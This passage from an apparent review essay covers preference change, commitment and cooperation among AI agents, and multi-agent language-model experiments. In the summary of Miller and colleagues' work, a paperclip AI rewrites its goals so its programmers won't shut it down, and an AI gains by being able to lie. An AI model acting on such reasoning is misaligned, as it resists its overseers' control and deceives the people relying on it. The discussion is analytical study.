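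Even above 4, the population never stabilised. Conditional cooperators sometimes failed to cooperate with each other, so unconditional cooperators did better and became more common. Defectors then multiplied by exploiting them, until conditional cooperators, who refused to cooperate with defectors, recovered. Placing the agents on a grid where they met only their neighbours made little difference. Salahshour and Couzin note that the model crucially assumes agents know each other's altruism perfectly, which may be true in small groups or where agents have reputations.

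### Changing preferences to win trust

An agent that can rewrite itself can change its preferences without selection. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that such an agent's current preferences could give it good reasons to change them.

They tell a story about an AI that wants only paperclips. Its programmers become afraid of it and consider turning it off. It could promise to care about them, but they would realise it would break the promise once it had nothing to fear. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

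Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can produce more paperclips by changing its utility function than by taking the same actions without changing, because others react to the change itself. The agent therefore gains only if it needs something from others and they can see at least part of its utility function. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has little to gain.

In the valley, suppose A can protect 20 people on its own. If A also cared about the forest, B would let it use the forest's water, and A could protect 35 people even while spending part of its time on trees. A's present utility function ranks 35 above 20, so A should change. The general argument for protecting goals also has A compare futures by its present goal, but here that comparison favors changing the goal, because B can see what A cares about and responds to it.

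Agents that expect to meet again can also earn trust by building a reputation. Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to change preferences makes reputation less reliable, because an agent that cheats could later rewrite itself and win back trust. An agent also looks suspicious if it could make itself honest but doesn't. They compare this to a spell that forces you to tell the truth. If everyone knew you could cast it before a trial, refusing would count against you.

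Complete honesty can also be a disadvantage. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so if it stays silent, the attacker knows that the castle is weak. If a raid does 3 units of damage and destroying the castle does 10, an AI known to be honest loses 5 units on average, compared with 3 for an AI known to be capable of lying.

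An agent that agrees to change its preferences once may also end up with preferences it would originally have rejected. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, each giving equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful third AI then threatens war unless they learn to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. If fighting would leave them with 100 of each, and giving in would produce 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips, then fighting is worth 100 by their shared function and giving in is worth 150. They therefore give in, and the agent that originally wanted only paperclips now hates them.

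It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any later change that its original function would reject. But the thumbtack maximiser would then have trusted it less, because the original function would still have influenced its choices. Partners also have to worry that an agent has hidden a program that will later restore its old goal. The changed agent has the same worry, since it now wants to keep its new goal and can't be certain what its earlier self did. Guarding against such a reversal takes effort, which reduces what everyone gains from the change.

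### Preferences for hard bargaining

Visible preferences can also help an agent take more from its partners. Miller and colleagues consider two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has changed its utility function so that getting less than $80 would be terrible, the other does best to accept $20. If both have done this, they can't agree, so both get nothing.

Suppose two flexible agents would split the money equally. In a population where a share *d* of agents are demanding, a demanding agent averages 80(1 − *d*) and a flexible one averages 50(1 − *d*) + 20*d*. Agents gain by becoming demanding until the two averages are equal, which happens when 60% of agents are demanding. At that point 36% of negotiations fail and everyone averages $32. If all the agents had started flexible and been unable to change, they would have averaged $50.

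The group loses here because its members can change their preferences and show them to each other. These abilities also let agents win trust. Fixed utility functions would not necessarily prevent the loss, because an agent could get the same $80 by visibly committing to reject any lower offer. A group could try to forbid both methods, but each member would gain by secretly showing a demanding preference to one partner at a time.

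Strong competition could take this much further. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs that barely get enough resources to survive and that meet in pairs every day. Those that give more weight to influencing their partners, for instance by being reliable allies, get more resources. If half of one agent's utility depends on not betraying its friends and 51% of another's does, the second is the better ally. Each agent then has to keep giving up a little more of its original goal to keep up, until the survivors have almost nothing left of what they first wanted.

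This requires that they all have the same technology, that falling slightly behind is fatal, and that they can't agree to limit the competition. Miller and colleagues present it as a possibility. They also note that the survivors might not all become alike. If aggressive agents do well against passive ones but badly against each other, the population will contain some of each.

### Whether commitment can do the same work

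An agent with a fixed utility function can't change its goals to win trust, but it may be able to bind its future actions. For example, B might lend A ten trucks only if it is sure of getting them back. A could reassure B by coming to care about B's property, but only if A's preferences can change. Even with fixed preferences, A could fit the trucks with a device that drives them back to B on Friday. B wants its trucks back, so it should be equally happy with either option, as long as it can check that the device works.

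This suggests that, in general, binding itself to act a certain way should be at least as good for an agent, by its own standards, as changing its preferences. An agent could bind itself to do whatever it would do if its preferences changed. Other agents mostly care about what it will do, so they will respond in the same way if they can verify the binding as well as they could verify the change. Programs that read each other's code work like this ("Groups whose members have different fixed goals"). An agent that binds itself can also give up only what the deal requires and pursue its own goal the rest of the time.

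One exception is that others may care about the goal itself. Miller and colleagues give the extreme case of a villain with a brain scanner who will destroy everything you value unless you change what you value. No promise about your behaviour will satisfy the villain. Similarly, people often want their friends to be sincere, though perhaps partly because sincerity helps predict what a friend will do.

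Either method can be cheaper. Suppose each binding agreement between A and B costs 1 to write and check. Changing A's preferences costs 30 once, and afterwards A spends 50 a year on the forest beyond what any agreement would have required. The change therefore costs 80 in the first year, which is more than 40 agreements would cost but less than 200 would. Partners who deal with each other often, in many small ways, therefore have the most to gain from caring about each other. However, they could also sign one broad agreement covering all their dealings, which would remove much of that advantage.

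How believable each method is depends on what others can inspect. B can take apart a device that returns trucks, but it may not be able to find a goal in a neural network, let alone confirm that the goal will last. By contrast, people can't install a device in their heads that controls what they do next year, but their friends can learn a good deal about their feelings from their faces and habits. This may be one reason human groups depend so much on affection and loyalty, but that reason wouldn't apply to software that can bind itself.

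A binding agreement also leaves the agent with a motive to get around it. If A has agreed to return the trucks by Friday but still cares only about people, it may return them with empty tanks. If A cared about B's forest too, it would fill them. The drafters can add a clause about fuel, but they would still have to anticipate every other way A might neglect the trucks, such as leaving them with worn tyres.

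Situations that nobody foresaw are the hardest problem for commitments. Suppose A and B agree to share pumps during a flood, but a fire breaks out instead. The agreement doesn't mention fires, so A keeps its pumps. They might have agreed in advance to let a third party decide, or to do whatever they would have agreed on if they had foreseen the situation. The second rule needs someone to apply it honestly, and A would be tempted to conclude that it would have agreed to very little. If A's preferences had changed instead, it would send the pumps. But it could also surprise B, for example by flooding a village to save the trees, because new preferences can have unexpected effects in situations nobody foresaw.

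To avoid any gaps, A could bind itself to act in every situation as if it gave equal weight to people and trees. It would then do what a changed agent would do, even in unforeseen cases. The two would differ only if the binding broke, because the bound A would then go back to acting for people alone. While the binding holds, A's goal no longer affects what it does, so the claim that fixed goals are enough becomes partly a matter of how we describe A.

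A fixed utility function could also include keeping promises from the start. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it has. If a designer builds this goal in, the agent can make binding promises without ever changing its preferences. The agents that need to change their preferences are those whose initial goal gives promises no weight and that have no other way to bind themselves.

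### Norms and roles

Many people who doubt that fixed goals are enough for collective intelligence are thinking of human groups. People follow rules about fairness and honesty when nobody is watching, and they often feel bad when they break them. A nurse or a judge may start by doing what the job requires and come to care about doing it well. On this view, norms and roles hold groups together because members adopt them as their own goals, and an agent that treated every rule as a means to something else would be a poor colleague.

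Groups need much less supervision when their members have internalised norms. In the battery game, an egoist gains 2 batteries by defecting against a cooperator, so a group can deter egoists only with an expected penalty of more than 2. If inspectors catch one cheat in twenty, the fine has to be more than 40 batteries, which most agents may not have. Members who dislike cheating don't need to be inspected. Roles also help in unforeseen situations, because a good nurse in a strange emergency will try to do what a nurse should do, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

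There is substantial but disputed evidence that people have such goals. Salahshour and Couzin cite many experiments in which people cooperate on condition that others do. Dridi and Akçay report evidence that cooperation is rewarding in the brains of humans and other primates. They also report the objection that participants in experiments may seem generous because they don't fully understand the game's payoffs, and become more selfish as they learn them. Neither kind of evidence shows how much of a person's concern for others developed through joining a group and how much was there already.

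The judge is probably the hardest case for an agent with fixed goals. Suppose A serves as a judge because a fair court is good for the valley's people, and someone offers it a bribe large enough to buy medicine for fifty of them. If A is sure that nobody will find out, its goal may favour taking the money. A judge who cares about justice for its own sake would refuse. A can still reason that people won't trust the court if they expect judges like A to take secret bribes, so it would do better to commit to refusing bribes before anyone offers one. But A has to think of this before the first offer, and the commitment has to hold even when the bribe is very large.

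A fixed utility function can also refer to norms without listing them. A designer could give A the goals of keeping the people well and following whatever rules the valley's council has adopted. When the council changes a rule, A changes its behavior but not its terminal goals. This would capture much of what people do when they move to a new country or join a new profession. However, the designer has to decide in advance what A should do if the council adopts a cruel rule, whereas a person can revise the balance between loyalty and conscience as they go.

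That freedom to revise also has risks. People can internalise the norms of a criminal gang as well as a hospital's, and they may keep a norm long after it has stopped being useful. If every member's goals can change, the whole group can drift towards aims that none of its founders would have accepted, and there may be no member left who objects. Language models change their stated views when they talk to each other ("Experiments with groups of language-model agents"), but this could reflect either a new belief or a role the model is playing.

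Human norms are therefore strong evidence that groups benefit when members care about rules and roles for their own sake. They are weaker evidence that members must acquire this concern over time. People have to learn norms because nobody can build them into a newborn, but a designer can give an agent a concern for norms from the start. Specifying a good one may still be much harder than letting the agent learn it from others who behave well.

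### Whether selection favours cooperators

The AI researcher Ivan Vendrov argues that selection favours cooperators. If he is right, uncooperative AI systems should lose out in the long run, whatever their designers intended. One reason to think so is that cooperators do better together than defectors do. If ten cooperators each play the battery game once with every other member of their group, each gets 9 × 3 = 27 batteries, while members of a group of ten defectors get only 9 each. The cooperative group can support more members, and agents that can choose their partners will want to join it.

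The advantage depends on who meets whom. Suppose instead that one group has eight cooperators and two defectors, and another has two cooperators and eight defectors. The first group still does much better, with 250 batteries in total against 142. But defectors do better than cooperators within each group, and they average 21.8 batteries across both groups, compared with 17.4 for cooperators. If agents reproduce in proportion to their batteries, cooperators become rarer even though cooperative groups have more batteries. Cooperators need some way to find each other and keep defectors out, which again depends on what agents can observe.

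Selection also depends on what agents do, whatever their reasons. An agent that cooperates because it wants paperclips and needs allies does as well as one that enjoys cooperating, as long as they act alike. If conditions change so that agents can gain from betrayal without being punished, the two will behave differently, but earlier selection won't have separated them. A long record of cooperation is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would treat partners it no longer needed.

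Differences in power also limit the argument. Cooperation benefits an agent when the other side has something to offer or can do some harm, so selection for cooperation among strong AI systems needn't make them kind to people or to weaker systems. A group of cooperators can also work together against outsiders, like the sellers who keep prices high by promising to match each other's prices. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that quickly becomes the most powerful agent to have little reason to change its goals, since it doesn't have to care how others treat it. Selection couldn't replace it either, because it would have no rivals.

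Selection may also work faster among AI systems than among animals, because developers can copy a successful system thousands of times in a day and discard an unsuccessful one. Developers do much of this selecting, and they will favour systems that cooperate with whoever pays for them. If buyers can't tell reliable systems from ones that only seem reliable, both kinds will sell equally well.

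## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Every instance of a language model uses the same weights, which normally don't change while the instance works. An instance can change its answers after reading new text, but it starts each job with the same dispositions as the others. A group of instances can therefore partly stand in for a group of copies with stable goals.

Experiments with groups of language-model agents only partially test whether agents with fixed goals can become collectively intelligent, because language models may not have fixed utility functions and researchers often give instances different instructions, which can work like temporary goals. A group's success shows that its members can work together without any change to their weights, but its failure may be due to fixed dispositions, poor communication, a weak model or an unsuitable task.

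### Why copies add less than their number suggests

Copies have had the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* copies each estimate how many people in the valley are ill, and the group takes the average. Each estimate's error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two copies have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then:

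(1/*n*²) × [*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rσ*²] = *σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The *nσ*² comes from the copies' own variances. The rest comes from pairs of copies, since each of the *n* copies has a correlated error with *n* − 1 others. An average of *m* independent estimates would have variance *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent estimates:

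*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.3, ten agents count as 10/3.7 = 2.7, and a hundred count as 100/30.7 = 3.3. This count never exceeds 1/0.3, or about 3.33, however many agents join.

The limit exists because averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between copies. If each error has a variance of 100 and *r* is 0.3, then 30 is shared and 70 varies between copies. Averaging ten copies reduces the 70 to 7, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.7, but the shared 30 remains. The typical error falls from 10 for one copy to 6.1 for ten and 5.5 for a hundred.

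This formula applies only to copies that repeat the same work. If ten copies each inspect a different well, all ten reports are useful, however alike the copies are. The formula can also be too optimistic, because it leaves out any constant bias. If every copy always misses a fifth of the sick, averaging their results won't correct the error.

Averaging still helps in practice. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, sent GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a total of 960 prompts asking for rough estimates on eight problems. Three of the problems used anonymised financial data so that the models couldn't recall the answers. Combining answers, whether from one model or several, cut the average percentage error by up to 37 points. The agents didn't talk to each other, so these gains came from aggregation alone. The combined estimates also used more computation than the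 baseline, because each drew on many answers instead of one.

### The Ringelmann effect

In the early twentieth century, the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulling together each contributed less as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar pattern in language models. They let the correlation between agents depend on the size of the team, setting *r* = *cn*<sup>−β</sup>. Putting this into the formula for the effective number and dividing by *n* gives the effective share of the team:

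*R*(*n*) = *n*<sub>eff</sub>/*n* = 1 / (1 + *c*(*n* − 1)*n*<sup>−β</sup>)

The two parameters, *c* and *β*, determine how the effective number grows with team size. If *β* is 0, the correlation stays at *c*, and the effective number can't exceed 1/*c*. If *β* is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more slowly than the team. At *β* = 0.25, for example, doubling it eventually takes 16 times as many agents. If *β* is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team.

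Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The tests were 724 hard multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard), 1,017 arithmetic word problems (GSM-Hard) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). Each agent first answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Before each revision, agents in debates saw their teammates' previous answers. In a self-correction condition, each saw only its own previous answer, and in a third condition, each saw answers to other questions.

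The main measure of effective team size was the variety of the final answers. A team that splits evenly between two answers counts as 2, and a team that agrees completely counts as 1. On the word problems, 30 debating agents counted as about 1.8, while 30 agents that only corrected their own answers counted as about 6. The table gives the ceiling, 1/*c*, for three kinds of debating team.

| Test | Copies of a 7B model | Copies of a 32B model | Three model families mixed |
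|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| GSM-Hard | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

(7B and 32B mean 7 billion and 32 billion weights.)

Agents that all give the right answer also have an effective number of 1, so a low ceiling doesn't always indicate failure. This probably explains part of the larger model's low figures. Still, a team that always agrees gains nothing from adding members, whether its answers are right or wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how strongly the agents' correctness was correlated, and the effective number reached a ceiling by that measure too.

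Debate improved the agents' answers, but apparently not because they learned from each other. An agent seems to get most of the benefit by checking its own work, without reading the other agents' answers. On the word problems, accuracy started at about 10% and rose by 16.4 percentage points with debate and 18.2 with self-correction. On all three tests, the difference between the two methods was statistically within five percentage points.

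In the simple model of how agents come to agree, a dissenting agent has the same chance of adopting the majority's answer each time it reads it. If that chance is 10%, the probability that the agent still dissents after six readings is 0.9⁶, or 53%. It makes little difference whether the agent reads one teammate's answer in each of six rounds or three answers in each of two. In the experiments, groups reached similar levels of agreement when the number of teammates each agent read, multiplied by the number of rounds, was the same, though the match was looser when there was only one round.

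The two-parameter law is also useful for planning. When it was fitted to Qwen teams of two, three and five agents, it predicted the results for teams of seven to 30 with an average error of 5.5%. For two other small models, the average errors were 11.9% and 5.8%.

Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that, of the changes they tested, only mixing model families raises the ceiling. But copies that had read irrelevant answers had ceilings of about 1.5 on MMLU-Hard and 1.9 on GPQA, close to those of the mixed teams. So a team can become more varied because its members are confused, and variety is useful only if it brings in right answers that would otherwise be missing. Mixing models is a more promising way to do that, and it doesn't require mixing goals, since two different models could work for the same impersonal goal while making different mistakes.

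These comparisons held team size and the number of revisions constant, but not computation. Debate used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) per effective agent as self-correction. The main experiments also didn't give a single agent as much computation as the whole team, so they don't show that one agent would have done as well.

### Comparing a group with one agent

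That missing comparison matters because a group usually uses more computation than one agent. Suppose one agent solves 50 of a hundred problems and a group of five solves 60. If the single agent would have solved 66 with five times the computing, collaboration made things worse. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose measuring this with a ratio they call collaboration gain:

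Γ = (group's performance) / (best performance of one agent with the same resources)

In the example, Γ is 60/66, or 0.91. Comparing the group with the original single agent would have given 1.2 and made the collaboration look successful.

Groups can do badly even when they can use more computation. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) built groups of one to eight agents. Each group ran on a single model, either a small or a large version of Llama-3.1 or Qwen2.5. The agents had different personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent then wrote the final answer.

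Groups of the small models got worse as agents joined, while groups of the large ones often improved and then declined. In abstract algebra, for example, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. The researchers had padded the conversations to the same length, so longer inputs couldn't explain the decline. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51. These differences are weak evidence that any particular group size is best.

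A single agent reasoning step by step matched or beat the best of these groups on reasoning tasks, and the gap was largest on difficult competition mathematics. Li and colleagues think that passing an argument from agent to agent broke it into fragments that no agent put back together. The groups used more total computation than the single agent. Over three rounds, four agents read earlier messages 66 times in all, and eight agents read them 276 times. Results on coding and open-ended writing were mixed, and more structured groups sometimes beat a single agent.

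In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that dividing the work into roles improved agents' results on more than 80 command-line tasks, such as managing servers. Their smallest team had a solver, a tester and an agent that summarised the result. Teams of five added an explorer, which studied the system first, and an approver, which could send work back. Teams of seven also separated planning from solving. The agents shared short summaries instead of full records of their work.

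With both GPT-5-mini and the smaller GPT-5-nano, the team of five did best. Larger teams ran into time limits, and all the systems were inconsistent between runs. Cost rose roughly in proportion to team size, so the study didn't hold computation equal. Some of the gain may have come simply from the extra computation, since a single agent could also explore, solve, test and try again.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, came closer to an equal comparison. They ran 260 combinations of task, model and organisation, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each group had the same maximum total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer. Some groups had a central coordinator, some discussed the task as equals, and some combined the two. In the rest, the agents worked independently and a program joined their outputs. The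 table shows how the worst and best kinds of group compared with a single agent on five sets of tasks.

| Tasks | Worst kind of group | Best kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, the score rose from 0.349 for one agent to 0.631 for a group with a coordinator, a relative increase of 81%. In Minecraft, the score fell from 0.568 for one agent to 0.170 for independent agents, a relative decrease of 70%. On a sixth set of tasks, at the command line, independent agents scored 2% higher than one agent, and groups with a coordinator scored 19% lower, also in relative terms.

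The agents' records help explain the difference. A financial question might require news, company filings and several calculations, which different agents can handle at the same time. To make a wall in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. A group with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, because the recipe was instantly available and every agent could see the inventory.

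Extra agents also tended to do more harm than good once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less room for improvement to offset the overhead of coordinating. A statistical model using such features explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, though it picked the best form of organisation in 87% of the cases held back for testing. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones in the study, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because newer models should be able to solve more of these tasks alone, they should need less help from other agents, but they can also attempt longer tasks that may be easier to divide.

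Equal limits on steps don't guarantee equal computation. Kim and colleagues report that coordination added 58% to 515% overhead, depending on the type of group. The independent agents' poor results don't show that pooling separate answers fails, because the program that joined their outputs neither compared them nor took a vote. Still, the gain in financial analysis is the best evidence among these studies that copies of one model can achieve more by dividing work than one copy can by doing it all.

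### Influence in groups of hundreds

Larger groups also have to combine more separate pieces of work. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied this in 1.5 million interactions within groups of eight to 512 agents. The agents in each group had the same model, prompt and tools. They worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question answering, and their connections ranged from simple chains to dense networks.

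The researchers traced how agents built on each other's claims. An agent could divide a claim into new tasks, revise it, contradict it or merge it with others. Most claims led to little further work, but a few set off very long chains. Chains ten times as long were roughly 170 times as rare. This pattern held except among the very longest chains, which were cut off by limits on computation and memory.

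Claims that had already attracted attention attracted more. In Venkatesh and Cui's model, the chance that an agent picks claim *i* depends on *x*<sub>i</sub>, the amount of activity the claim has already prompted:

*P*(*i*) = *x*<sub>i</sub><sup>β</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> *x*<sub>j</sub><sup>β</sup>

This *β* measures how strongly agents favor popular claims and is unrelated to the *β* in the Ringelmann law. Suppose one claim has prompted eight responses and another two. With *β* = 0, an agent is equally likely to pick either. With *β* = 1, it picks the more popular claim 80% of the time, and with *β* = 2, 94% of the time.

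Agents whose claims caught on early stayed influential. In large groups, the most active tenth of participating agents accounted for up to about a third of the activity, 24 percentage points more than an equal share. The agents were identical, so greater ability doesn't explain the uneven activity, and being more active doesn't by itself make an agent a specialist.

Merging didn't keep up with branching in large groups with long chains. Small groups with short chains had about 21 merges for every hundred events that expanded the work, while the longest chains among 512 agents had only seven. Success was highest when agents interacted a moderate amount, and 68% of the runs with the most intense interaction failed. Hard tasks may have caused both the intense arguments and the failures, so this pattern alone doesn't show that too little merging caused the runs to fail.

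Venkatesh and Cui tested that explanation by changing how the groups worked. Their method, Deficit-Triggered Integration, tracks the balance between branching and merging in each chain. When branching exceeds merging by too much, it holds back new branches and sends agents to combine the existing ones before normal work resumes. This raised success rates by 2.07% to 12.34% in relative terms, so a group that had succeeded half the time would succeed about 56% of the time after the largest improvement. The gains were largest for planning in densely connected groups, where merging had fallen furthest behind.

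The remedy addressed a coordination problem that shared goals leave unsolved, and it required no change to the agents' weights or goals. But these experiments compared groups only with other groups, so they don't show whether 512 agents achieved more than one agent could have with the same computation. The researchers also gave larger groups larger workloads, which makes it harder to separate the effect of group size from that of the task.

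### Whether discussion changes what agents want

Agents' positions often converge during a discussion. In 362 debates between copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports an average similarity of 0.88 between final positions after three rounds, on a scale where 1 means the same position, although nobody had told the agents to agree. This score may exaggerate the consensus because it is based on similarity of meaning, and opposing statements about the same subject can score high.

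It is also unclear how much of this movement comes from the discussion. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, gave six models the profiles of Korean citizens and had them discuss policies on the environment and the birth rate. Each group had six agents, three on each side of the issue, and each agent spoke once in each of three rounds. Before the discussion and after each round, every agent stated its position in a private survey.

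Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and most of the evenly divided groups ended with a clear majority. In a repeat of the experiment, agents saw only their own earlier statements. For five of the six models, these groups reached almost the same result as the groups that had talked. Asking the agents again, with no statements in between, changed 16% of the answers but left the groups close to evenly divided. Much of the change therefore came from the agents writing about the question rather than hearing one another.

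Groups also tended to end with similar positions whether they started all in favour, all against or evenly split. They seemed to be drifting towards the model's usual answer. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found related evidence by asking models directly about issues that groups of their copies had discussed. The group's majority matched the direct answer in about 65% to 76% of cases, even though the agents started with different evidence and positions. Groups could also lose important facts while reaching agreement.

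Far fewer agents changed sides when Jang and colleagues instructed each one to restate its starting position in one line, even if the researchers had assigned that position. More agents changed sides again when the researchers hid each agent's own statements from it during the survey, but not when they hid those of a teammate on the same side. Agents seem to have kept their positions largely because they could read their own earlier statements.

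None of this shows that the agents' goals changed. Suppose B speaks for the forest and, after a discussion, agrees to send every pump to the village. B may have learned that the village is on fire, which would change its beliefs and plans but not its goal. It may also have gone along with the majority, stopped playing its role or started to care less about the forest. The agreement alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

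Private answers help to rule out the possibility that agents agree only to be polite. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), agents discussed moral statements and tried to agree on a rating from 1 to 7. Each then gave a private rating, after being told to assume that the others wouldn't see it. But the discussion was still in each agent's context, so a changed rating could reflect a new argument or a role the agent was continuing to play.

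Researchers can also measure an agent's priorities separately from its conclusions. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) checks whether agents representing different interests in running healthcare agree, and whether they keep the priorities of their roles. It also compares their discussions with a formula that averages their preferences without any conversation. If B still ranks forests first after agreeing to send the pumps, it has compromised. If its ranking has moved towards A's, the discussion has erased a difference it was supposed to take into account.

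Even a changed ranking could come from a changed belief. To check, researchers could leave the discussion in place but tell B that the report of the fire was false. If B still prefers to leave its pumps in the village, a change in goals becomes more plausible, though B might just be sticking to what it said earlier.

Deleting a discussion from an agent's context can't show whether the discussion changed the agent's goal or only gave it new information, because deletion removes both. If the weights are frozen, deletion returns the instance to its original dispositions. Whether its goal changed in the meantime depends partly on whether the agent is defined as the model alone or as the model together with its instructions and memory. If the agent is the model alone, discussion can't change its goals. If the agent includes the memory, it could acquire new goals over a long run without a change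 to its weights.

A new ranking might not affect how an agent works, either, because Zhou and Ackerman found that models worked no harder for outcomes they ranked highly. The discussion experiments show that agents' stated positions are easy to change, and that a designer who needs several points of view should keep reminding agents of their roles. They provide little evidence about whether a group benefits when its members' terminal goals change, which is the question theories of preference change address ("Whether changing preferences makes groups work better").

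### Two cases from outside the laboratory

Researchers usually decide in advance which agents may talk to each other. But in August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that large numbers of agents meant to work separately had coordinated.

In the other case, a person organised the work. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026 he described using about 50 workflows, each a series of steps that agents carry out, to port (rewrite) Bun for a different language or environment.

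Porting a program suits this approach well. The old program already shows what the new one should do, so agents working on different parts don't have to settle every aim by discussion. Developers can also run many of the parts to check them, which makes it easier to catch errors that all the copies share. Both features make porting more like the financial analysis in Kim's experiments than the crafting in Minecraft, although the finished parts still have to work together.

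Sumner's account is evidence that agents can contribute to a large piece of real software, which most of the laboratory tasks can't show. But a single project has no comparison group, so we can't know from it how one agent would have done with the same computation and more time, or how much the outcome depended on the person who divided the work and judged the results.
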